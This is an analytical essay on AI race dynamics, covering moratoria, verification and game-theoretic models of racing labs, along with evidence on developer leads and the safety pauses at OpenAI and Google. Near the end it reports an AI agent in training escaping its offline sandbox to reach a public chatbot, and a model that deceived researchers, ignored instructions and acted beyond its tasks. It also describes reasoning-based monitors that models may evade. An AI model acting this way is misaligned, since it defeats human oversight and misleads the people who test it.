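A limit on perplexity still has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because it would catch at least some of the progress that comes from using computing power more efficiently. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such efficiency, according to a post Mowshowitz quotes from an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides up its computing power. These measures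 are harder to reduce to a single number, but they come closer to what people are worried about.

### Stopping development

Some people want to stop the development of superintelligence. Many would still allow AI for particular jobs, such as medical research, and would ban only systems that are general, autonomous and smarter than people. They think people can decide not to build a technology, as governments have done with biological weapons.

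The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky takes one of the most uncompromising positions. In a 2023 article in *Time*, which Katzke and Futerman quote, he wrote that countries enforcing a moratorium should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and should fear a war less than a violation. His conclusion follows if he is right that a single violation could kill everyone, but people who think a violation would probably do much less harm would consider it reckless to start a war to prevent one.

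Katzke and Futerman want states to agree not to develop superintelligence, but they think an agreement could work without this threat. They would limit the agreement to the largest general-purpose projects, because a treaty on all AI would be unworkable. Inspectors can't easily tell military from civilian uses of ordinary AI, and armies and businesses use it everywhere. A superintelligence project would be easier to identify, and no economy would depend on it until it was finished.

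### Would an agreement hold?

An agreement needs a way to check that everyone is keeping it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections open enough to prove compliance can also reveal secrets that threaten a country's security. AI companies already have a version of this problem. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but rivals had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Two governments that see each other as enemies would presumably be less willing to do so.

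Katzke and Futerman reply that verification doesn't have to be perfect. In their example, a country gets 10 points if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and nothing if only its rival races. If p is the chance that the rival is holding back, the country should hold back when 10p > 2p + (1 − p), or when p is above about 11%. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers, p has to be above 33%. But if racing alone is worth 9 points instead of 2, the country needs to be more than 50% sure that its rival is holding back, and if it is worth more than 10, the country should race even when it is certain of that. How good inspections must be therefore depends on how much a country would gain by cheating, which is what supporters and opponents of racing disagree about.

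Large data centres are easy to see from space, which helps inspectors for now. Katzke and Futerman admit that this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or train with far fewer chips. The efficiency gains the METR employee described are a reason to negotiate early, while powerful AI still needs data centres that satellites can find.

Belfield gives an example of what can happen without good verification. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons but assumed that the United States would cheat, and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States had in fact ended its programme, but the convention provided for no routine inspections that could have corrected the mistake.

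A second objection is that a pause favours whoever breaks it. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If that government considers a Chinese victory as bad as human extinction, it will go ahead. They answer that if an agreement cut the chance of China building it from 20% to 5%, the same government, with the same priorities, would do better to hold back.

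Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think this certainty is unrealistic, because each country's behaviour affects the other's. Their table favours racing in that case (1 against 0), although they note that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, which would change the numbers. They also suggest penalties for cheating, such as severe economic sanctions, but acknowledge that few concrete proposals are strong enough for stakes this high.

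Deterrence might fill the gap. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed that states threaten to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence, first covertly, then with cyberattacks and as a last resort with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain time, but they are unsure whether it's wise. If projects become too secure to hack, only the missiles are left, and a government that is wrong about what a data centre is doing could start a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman worry less about enforcement and think fear of such a conflict may be enough to make countries comply. Their argument is weak here because it relies on the danger of war that they want an agreement to remove.

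The most immediate obstacle to slowing down is that governments may not want to. When Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September 2026, Donald Trump answered, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Open Magazine reported. OpenAI responded to the politics by presenting cooperation as American leadership. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published that month, calls for common measurements, shared incident reporting and international standards, with the United States in the lead. This framing may make cooperation more acceptable to a government that dislikes restraint, but less acceptable to China.

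Katzke and Futerman agree that political will is a bigger barrier than technology. They assume that governments are rational and well informed, and expect leaders who understand the dangers to prefer cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise point to the Cold War, when rivals cooperated despite deep distrust. But Trump's statement suggests that a leader can accept that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage without accepting the conclusion Katzke and Futerman draw from it. Their argument gives such a leader a reason to cooperate, but doesn't make it likely that he will.

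Belfield puts more hope in scientists. The United States probably wouldn't have rushed to build the bomb without their advocacy, and it couldn't have succeeded without their work. AI researchers could refuse to campaign for a national sprint or to take part in one. They would have to refuse before AI can do most of the work without them.

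## Does competition make AGI more dangerous?

Several researchers have built formal models of AI races in which the developers' incentives create pressure to cut safety. In these models, two developers racing each other generally take more risk than one developer alone. The results differ on whether adding more developers increases the risk further, and on whether fear of a catastrophe slows anyone down.

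All of these models' results follow from assumptions, including the chosen numbers behind every risk figure here, because nobody has observed a race to AGI from start to finish. Most of the models also assume that safety slows a developer down or weakens its product. If Brundage is right that safety can help to sell AI, those models overstate the danger. The models are most useful for finding out which beliefs a conclusion depends on.

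### Giving up safety to win

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which measures how fast it could go without any precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. A team with a capability of 0.9 that chooses a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.4, so it loses to a less capable team that scores 0.5 with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.2.

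The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions matter. Each team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

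Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can, but if it takes too many precautions, the second team can overtake it by taking fewer. If the leader's safety is s, the second team has to go just below s − Δ to win, and winning is then worth about s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s. The second team therefore leaves the leader alone as long as

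s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The safest the leader can afford to be is Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

In an example with an enmity of 0.5, if the gap is 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the leader tried a safety of 0.3 instead, the second team could win with a safety just under 0.2. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.2 to the second team and losing only 0.15, so it would cut its precautions and overtake. If the gap is 0.4, the leader can choose a safety of 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%. With a gap of 0.5 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

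Enmity matters as much as the gap. With the same small gap of 0.1, the leader could be completely safe if enmity were 0.1, but the risk would rise to 90% if enmity were 1.

#### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), so extra teams tend to bring the runner-up closer to the leader. Going from two teams to five halves the average gap, from μ/3 to μ/6.

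The risk of disaster also depends on what the teams know in the model. These are the risks from the model's formulas when enmity is 0.5 and maximum capability is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A race to build AGI is safest when no team knows its position. If a team in that situation cuts its precautions a little, it becomes only slightly more likely to win, and it makes its AI more dangerous in all the cases where it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to cut precautions.

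Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capabilities or only their own depends on the number of teams, their enmity and the maximum capability. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the risk of disaster is 0% if they know no one's capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if they know everyone's.

Extra teams can also lower the risk, but only in the narrow case where each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 4, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

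Developers have little control over how much skill matters, but they may be able to reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same model a pledge by every company to give part of its profits to good causes if it wins. Losing is then less bad, because some of the winner's gains go to things the loser also cares about.

Suppose the companies pledge half the prize, and each values donated money 80% as much as money it wins itself. An enmity of 0.5 then has the same effect as one of about 0.28, and with a gap of 0.1, the risk falls from 80% to 64%. If they pledged everything, nobody would have a reason to cut safety to win. Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, but acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to break its promise.

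### Does a third developer make things worse?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

There is also a critical number of firms above which they expect to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

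Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, but building it has a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 150. Building AGI then has an expected value of −12.5 (0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 150), so a firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival will otherwise build it at the same risk, the firm expects −67.5 from holding back, so it still prefers to build AGI first.

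This could explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. It also means a company's call for regulation is weak evidence of good intentions. Even a firm that cared only about profit would want a rule that slowed everyone down, because the rule would let it escape a race it expects to lose money on.

Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI. When the number of firms is below the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can put more into safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Davidson and Hadshar's worry about concentrating power in fewer projects would still apply.

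#### A model with months and percentages

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition might shorten the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each AI company decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn, so each new level of capability is less dangerous when the companies reach it.

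Each lab must decide whether another month of delay is worth it. Gan measures danger as an accumulated hazard, where 0.01 means roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe. If one rule bound every lab, waiting an extra month would only delay their profits, and they would accept it if it lowered the hazard by at least 0.0025.

A lab racing two others would demand a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much. It has two reasons to be less patient. Its own AI carries only a third of the total hazard, and a delay makes it less likely to win the market. With N labs, the reduction a lab demands is

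Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly cost of waiting (0.0025), π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize (0.5), and κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early (0.075). Three labs give 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083. The formula rises with N, so each extra lab makes the others less willing to wait.

| Who decides the pace | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
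| --- | --- | --- |
| One rule for every lab | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |

Much of the difference between the first row and the others comes from the inputs. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that three racing labs would use half their computing power for capability research, and chose κ to match. We therefore can't use the model to predict whether labs will race this hard, only to infer how much they must care about arriving early if they do. With 25% in place of 75%, a common rule still lowers the risk, to 3.8%.

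Labs following the common rule would also nearly stop capability research, spending only 0.06% of their computing power on it. If the rule could delay them by no more than a year, it could at best lower the risk from 75% to 47%.

#### Why two rivals might be the worst number

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that two competitors are more dangerous than three or more. In its model, each developer chooses how few restrictions to put on its AI. Fewer restrictions make the AI stronger, but past an unknown threshold, it causes a catastrophe for everyone.

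The risk depends only on the least restricted AI. A developer that is more careful than the most reckless one gives up strength without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match. All developers end up equally reckless, and how reckless depends on the one that most wants to win. It is also always possible that they all drop every restriction, because no developer can make the world safer by being careful alone.

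A third developer adds no separate danger, because it approaches the same threshold as the other two. It also makes a small advantage less valuable, because the leader still has to beat two rivals. Suppose winning is worth a tenth of what each developer would lose in a catastrophe, and a 1% stronger AI improves the odds against a rival by about 35%. If the risk also rises in proportion to how far restrictions are loosened, Polborn's formula gives a 42% chance of catastrophe with two developers and 32% with five.

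The formula exaggerates the improvement because it tests only whether a developer would gain from loosening its restrictions slightly. With five developers at a 32% risk, one of them could gain by loosening its restrictions by about 6% in a single step. If developers must also have nothing to gain from these larger steps, the lowest stable risk rises to about 38%. Two developers are still the worst case, but adding three more helps much less than the formula implies.

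The models differ partly in where they assume the danger comes from. In Polborn's, it lies at the same point for every developer. In Gan's, each lab's AI has its own chance of causing a disaster, which is closer to the argument that every extra project is another draw from an urn. Polborn's assumption is better if the most likely cause of disaster is a flaw in a method that everyone uses, while Gan's is better if it is a mistake by one company, such as a bad training run that its staff fail to notice.

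They also differ on what developers lose in a catastrophe. Gan's labs lose the profits they expected, so each lab has less to lose when more labs share the market. Polborn's developers lose their lives, and that loss is the same however many competitors there are, because "dead is dead". Executives probably care about both. Extra competitors become more dangerous the more executives think of a catastrophe as a business loss.

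### Does fear of a catastrophe slow anyone down?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, the prospect of a worse disaster might not make developers more careful. If a rival's failure would hurt a developer as much as its own, the developer faces the same harm from failure whether it waits or goes ahead. The decision then depends only on the prize for winning.

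Tan calls the result a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which players deploy AGI even though they expect to end up worse off. A worse disaster makes the region larger because it makes deployment a bad idea in more cases without giving anyone a reason to wait. For the same reason, Tan expects that smaller disasters along the way would not stop the race.

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) helps explain when this is true. It models two countries that each choose either to hold back or to race. Suppose getting AGI first is worth 100 and getting it second is worth 20. If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first, but a country that races alone has a 70% chance. If either country races, both lose an amount c because of the added danger. The table gives one country's expected payoffs.

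| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The country holds back | 60 | 44 − c |
| The country races | 76 − c | 60 − c |

If c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 25, they are in a trust dilemma, because each does better by holding back if its rival holds back (60 against 51) and by racing if its rival races (35 against 19). The switch between the two dilemmas happens at c = 16 in this example, and in general at c = (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A and B are the values of being first and second and x is the chance that a country holding back alone is first.

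If the rival races, racing is better by 16 however large c is, because c cancels out, as Tan describes. If the rival holds back, c matters a great deal. Tan explains the different conclusions in much the same way, noting that Abraham and colleagues consider countries that have yet to choose, while Tan assumes that the opponent is already racing. Fear of catastrophe can therefore help prevent a race but may do little to stop one that has already begun.

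Both results also depend on the assumption that the world is no safer when only one country holds back. Suppose instead that the loss is 10 if one country races and 30 if both do. Holding back against a racing rival is then worth 34, while racing is worth 30, so a country that fears catastrophe should hold back even if its rival doesn't. Abraham and colleagues say this change would alter their results. The change is plausible, since a country that stops racing also takes some pressure off its rival.

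Tan proposes two ways to make the prize or the loss from a disaster unequal again. One is to make whoever causes a disaster legally liable for twice what each player would lose. The other is to share the prize, as in a windfall clause. Tan argues that liability could deter a developer even though some disasters would leave no courts, because the developer can't know beforehand whether a failure would be survivable. This works only if the developer thinks there is a good chance that both courts and people able to sue would survive.

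#### Waiting for AGI

AGI probably won't arrive immediately after two countries make their choices, and the wait changes their incentives. Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which AGI might arrive in each round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does.

When c is 10, racing alone is worth 6 more than holding back if AGI arrives. If there is a 90% chance that it won't arrive this round, both countries can keep holding back as long as doing so earns each of them at least 0.67 more per round than racing alone would. If the chance is only 50%, holding back must earn each of them at least 6 more. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer.

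It is hard to see why a country would earn more from ordinary AI by going slower than its rival. But the condition for both countries to hold back is easier to meet if each can punish cheating by racing from then on. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, they only need to earn more from ordinary AI when both hold back than when both race.

#### When firms can watch each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and there is no danger unless a firm's AI gets ahead of it. The further ahead the AI gets, the greater the risk. The firms can race, or the firm in front can wait for its rival to catch up, after which both advance only as fast as safety research does.

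The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. In one example, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If racing carries a hazard below 0.5 per unit of time, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Above 1, pacing is still stable but always racing isn't, because a firm in front would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

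Faster safety research makes cooperation easier. The two thresholds are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β is how fast they shrink as its rival's capability grows. In the example, α = 2 and β = 1, so the thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2 if safety research moved at 90% of top speed.

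In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger encourages restraint because the leading firm can limit the danger by pausing. The most advanced AI in the world then stops getting more dangerous, at least until the rival catches up, and the rival wants to survive too. In Tan's model, waiting makes no one safer. But Fudenberg and Koh's firms will still race if AI is already too far ahead of safety research, because they would lose too much by waiting for the research to catch up.

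They also find that secrecy can make pacing harder. If a firm's newest models stay hidden for a while, it can build a lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by cheating. Armstrong and colleagues find that information is dangerous, but in their model teams choose their level of safety only once, so knowing about a rival can only help a team decide when to take a risk. Firms that can respond to each other can also use the information to check that the other is keeping the bargain.

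AI companies often change their plans, so Fudenberg and Koh's version is more realistic on this point. Their version supports publishing measurements of internal models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have started to do. Without an agreement to slow down, publishing them could still have the effect Armstrong and colleagues describe, since a company that learns its rival is close behind may hurry.

### Adding a careful developer

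Good intentions play a small part in most of these models. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their reasoning also works when enmity differs between teams. How safe the leader can be depends on how badly the second-place team wants to win, not on the leader's own enmity.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5. The gap is 0.4, so the risk is 20%. Then a third team joins with an enmity of 0.1, meaning it cares much less about who wins.

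- If its capability is 0.9, it comes second. It isn't willing to cut its precautions enough to overtake, so the leader still has to worry only about its old rival, and the risk stays at 20%. A newcomer with the same enmity as the others would have raised it to 80%.
- If its capability is 1.1, it takes the lead by 0.1 over a team that badly wants to win. The risk rises to 80%, despite the newcomer's good intentions.
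- If its capability is 1.6, it leads by 0.6 and can afford to be completely safe.

A careful newcomer therefore does good only if it gets far ahead. It does no harm in second place, but a lot of harm with a narrow lead. This counts against a strategy of staying just ahead of less careful rivals. However, the model leaves out the influence on rivals that Amodei calls the Race to the Top. If the newcomer in second place also persuaded the others to care less about winning, the risk would fall.

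In Polborn's model, a careful newcomer adopts the same loose restrictions as everyone else. It would accept stricter ones if the others did, but it gains nothing from being strict alone unless winning is worth nothing to it. Its arrival might still help a little by adding a competitor, but a reckless newcomer would help just as much if it wanted to win no more than the existing developers do.

Gan considers what would happen if one of three existing labs slowed to the pace of the common rule. The other two would reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. That is a large reduction for one company to achieve, though only about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone. But by Gan's formula, the company's chance of winning the race would fall from a third to about 1%, and few investors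 would fund that.

Doing more safety work without slowing down also has a limited effect. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that doesn't restrict how fast they develop AI. Gan tests what such an agreement could achieve by making all three modeled labs use 25% of their computing power for safety research instead of 5%. This reduces the risk from 75% to 54%, but the labs respond by putting all the rest into capability research. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to about 4%.

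Fudenberg and Koh see more potential for good intentions to help. They model firms that care only about their own profits, but note that firms would find it easier to pace themselves if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. A careful firm can't do this alone, because if its rival always races, it may just lose the lead by slowing down.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about what one firm can do. If a firm can credibly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may be better off. But Gan finds that when one of several evenly matched labs slows down slightly, the others slow down only if the prize for winning is large compared with what each lab is worth without it. With three labs, the prize has to be more than three times as large. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up.

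A cautious public project might be a better way to add a careful developer. According to UChicago Harris, a government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to be more careful. Although extra competitors are dangerous in the same model, a cautious project may be different because losing to it is less frightening than losing to a reckless one, so private companies have less reason to hurry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that cautious public entry helps only in some circumstances.

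A public project wouldn't need to win customers or satisfy investors, so it could accept falling behind more easily than a company like Anthropic could. But it would have to stay cautious even when a private company or another country was about to beat it. Politicians would then be under the most pressure to tell it to go faster, and if they did, the government would be funding another competitor in the race.

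## Is a lead long enough to pay for caution?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a front-runner can be only as careful as its lead allows. The case for putting a trustworthy developer in front therefore depends on that developer having a real lead and being willing to use it up on safety. What the companies did between 2021 and 2026 gives a rough check on both conditions.

### How far apart the developers were

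On the public evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic were about a month apart in November 2026, but it's unclear which was ahead. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models. Every leading model scored under 1% when the test came out in March. The best score therefore rose by roughly ten points a month over eight months, so the nine-point gap represents about a month of progress. But Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and a company would be unwise to rely on a lead that depends on the test setup.

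Google's Gemini 4 is in the same top group, and Google's history shows that positions can change. ChatGPT put Google on the defensive at the end of 2022. Three years later, Google's Gemini models pushed OpenAI into a "code red" to keep up, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*.

The best Chinese models trailed the American leaders by some months. In September, Donald Trump said the United States was leading China "by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Lifland considers this gap far too short for making superintelligence safe, though it may be a large lead in a contest to sell software.

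All these comparisons use released models, and companies hold their models back for different lengths of time. OpenAI decided on 7 August that its Astra model might have reached "Critical" hacking ability, the most serious level in its safety rules, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it was still only promising a broad release soon, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. Most outsiders therefore still couldn't test Astra almost a month after OpenAI's decision. If the real lead is also about a month, the error in measuring it is as large as the lead.

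On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If one company had been far ahead, it would probably have made such a discovery alone, so the statement suggests that their internal models are close too. This is weak evidence, because the companies named no algorithms and one may have made its discovery months before the other. They also said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public. If a single company had found a more serious weakness, it could have read a great many secrets, so even a short lead might matter a lot if it came at the wrong moment.

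### Could a lead of months become decisive?

The main reason to think so is still that AI does a growing share of AI research, and OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra in its "High" tier for AI self-improvement. For the earlier example of a rival on the same path, three months behind, the table shows how many times as capable as the rival the leader is, depending on how long ability takes to double and how long the leader pauses to work on safety.

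| Time for ability to double | No pause | One-month pause | Two-month pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.19 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| 3 months | 2.00 | 1.59 | 1.26 |
| 1 month | 8.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Faster progress makes the lead much more powerful without making it any longer. The rival still catches up after three months, and if ability doubles every month, each month of caution halves the leader's advantage. People hope a lead will give the leader both overwhelming strength and time to make its systems safe, but the leader has to divide the same months between the two. The more strength it could gain in a month, the more it gives up by spending that month on safety.

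A leader might try to get around this by using its advantage to stop its rivals, as Bostrom suggested a developer with a long enough lead might, and then taking as long as it liked over safety. But it would have to rely on its most powerful system to stop them before doing the safety work, so it would still take most of the risk that the lead was supposed to help it avoid.

A shortage of chips may keep progress from accelerating this much, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. Suppose experiments take up 60% of the time between one model and the next, and AI does the remaining work ten times faster. The whole cycle then takes 64% as long (0.6 + 0.04). Ability that used to double every 12 months would double in a little under eight, and the same three-month lead would put the leader 31% ahead, up from 19%. Even if the remaining work took no time, progress would be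 only 1.67 times as fast. People who expect a bigger acceleration can reply that AI will also choose better experiments and learn more from small ones, which would cut into the 60%. The efficiency gains that a METR employee described are some evidence for this.

A leader's knowledge also spreads to its rivals. They learn what is possible by seeing its products, and they can hire people who worked on them or steal what they can't work out. OpenAI's lead after ChatGPT lasted a long time, but it never gave OpenAI the power to stop Google from catching up. People did nearly all the research at both companies in those years, though, and the argument for a decisive advantage is that AI is starting to do more of it.

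If AI speeds up safety research too, a short lead could go further. OpenAI expects its models soon to do most of its security work, including defending against other models. If safety research ran ten times faster, a three-month pause would allow two and a half years of work at the old pace. Lifland has considered the companies' plans for this, calls them "nebulous", and still doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI and Lifland may be talking about different kinds of work. When an AI looks for holes in a network, people can easily check its answer, because the attack either works or fails. They have no comparable way to check an AI's argument that its successor is trustworthy. A lead will probably help much more with problems where people can easily check the AI's work.

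### Google's restraint before ChatGPT

Google is the best-known example of a front-runner that held back. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. In May 2021 it demonstrated LaMDA, a model built for conversation, but didn't open it to the general public. DeepMind described its own chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022 and didn't release it either.

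Anthropic had also built a chatbot without releasing it. According to Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily that November because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch. If that account is right, Anthropic's restraint did nothing to slow OpenAI, which was reacting to what it thought Anthropic would do. Szilárd made the same kind of mistake about Germany, and Ellsberg about the Soviet Union, but their mistakes were much more excusable because OpenAI's staff could have telephoned former colleagues at Anthropic.

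Mallaby writes that once consumers embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, and merged its two main AI laboratories the following April. Around that time, Hassabis complained to Mallaby that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

There is good evidence that a less careful rival took away Google's choice to wait, but it's doubtful that Google had used an 18-month lead for caution. A chatbot that answered questions directly threatened Google's search advertising, and one that made things up threatened its reputation, so a company with no interest in safety might have waited too. Hassabis was also sceptical of language models early on, according to Hidden Forces, and DeepMind was slow to see how much they would improve with size. If Google didn't know it had a lead, it couldn't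 have deliberately used it for caution. Keeping a product off the market also only helps with safety if someone uses the time to make it safer.

Google's wealth also gave DeepMind some slack. Hassabis told Axios at Davos that DeepMind felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about earning money from things like advertising, while OpenAI was testing ads and projecting a loss of $14 billion for 2026. A developer with a rich parent company can wait longer for revenue, which might let it take longer over safety too. But the same money paid for Google's recovery. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is so consumed with winning that it distorts DeepMind's mission.

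### What OpenAI stopped in 2026, and for how long

OpenAI's pauses are better evidence than Google's delay, because OpenAI stopped work on purpose and gave safety as the reason. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the paused jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

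OpenAI announced a broader slowdown on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to gather evidence on whether the models behaved as intended. OpenAI gave two reasons for the slowdown, the Hugging Face attack and the early signs of Astra's hacking ability. The second reason fell under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. The framework was already a year old, so at least part of the slowdown followed from an existing commitment.

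OpenAI also set rules for pausing future training runs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's monitors are supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff have to pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work. Fortune pointed to research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real aims. Pachocki said OpenAI knew of the problem and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their reasoning.

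This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. If that applied to everything OpenAI did, and progress depended only on computing power, the company would move at 83% of its former speed (1 ÷ 1.2). A three-month lead over a rival that did no monitoring would then last 18 months. Using up a lead slowly may suit a company better than one long pause, especially when the danger comes from day-to-day accidents.

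The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. An AI agent in training was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but it reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of internet addresses. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI abandoned that training run for good. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it confirmed the repair and tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running.

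OpenAI later said this pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). That is 11 days, but much of the work may have stopped for only about six, because the company at first halted just the affected run and, according to Condon, decided on the wider pause on 25 September.

OpenAI also cancelled a model during the pause, confirming on 28 September that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due in October and was expected to be much better at working without human help. In testing it ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated,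 and accessed apps*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, so customers waited perhaps a month or so longer for an improved model. But cancelling a nearly finished product is more expensive than delaying a training run, and this decision is the best single piece of evidence that a company near the front will sometimes put safety first.

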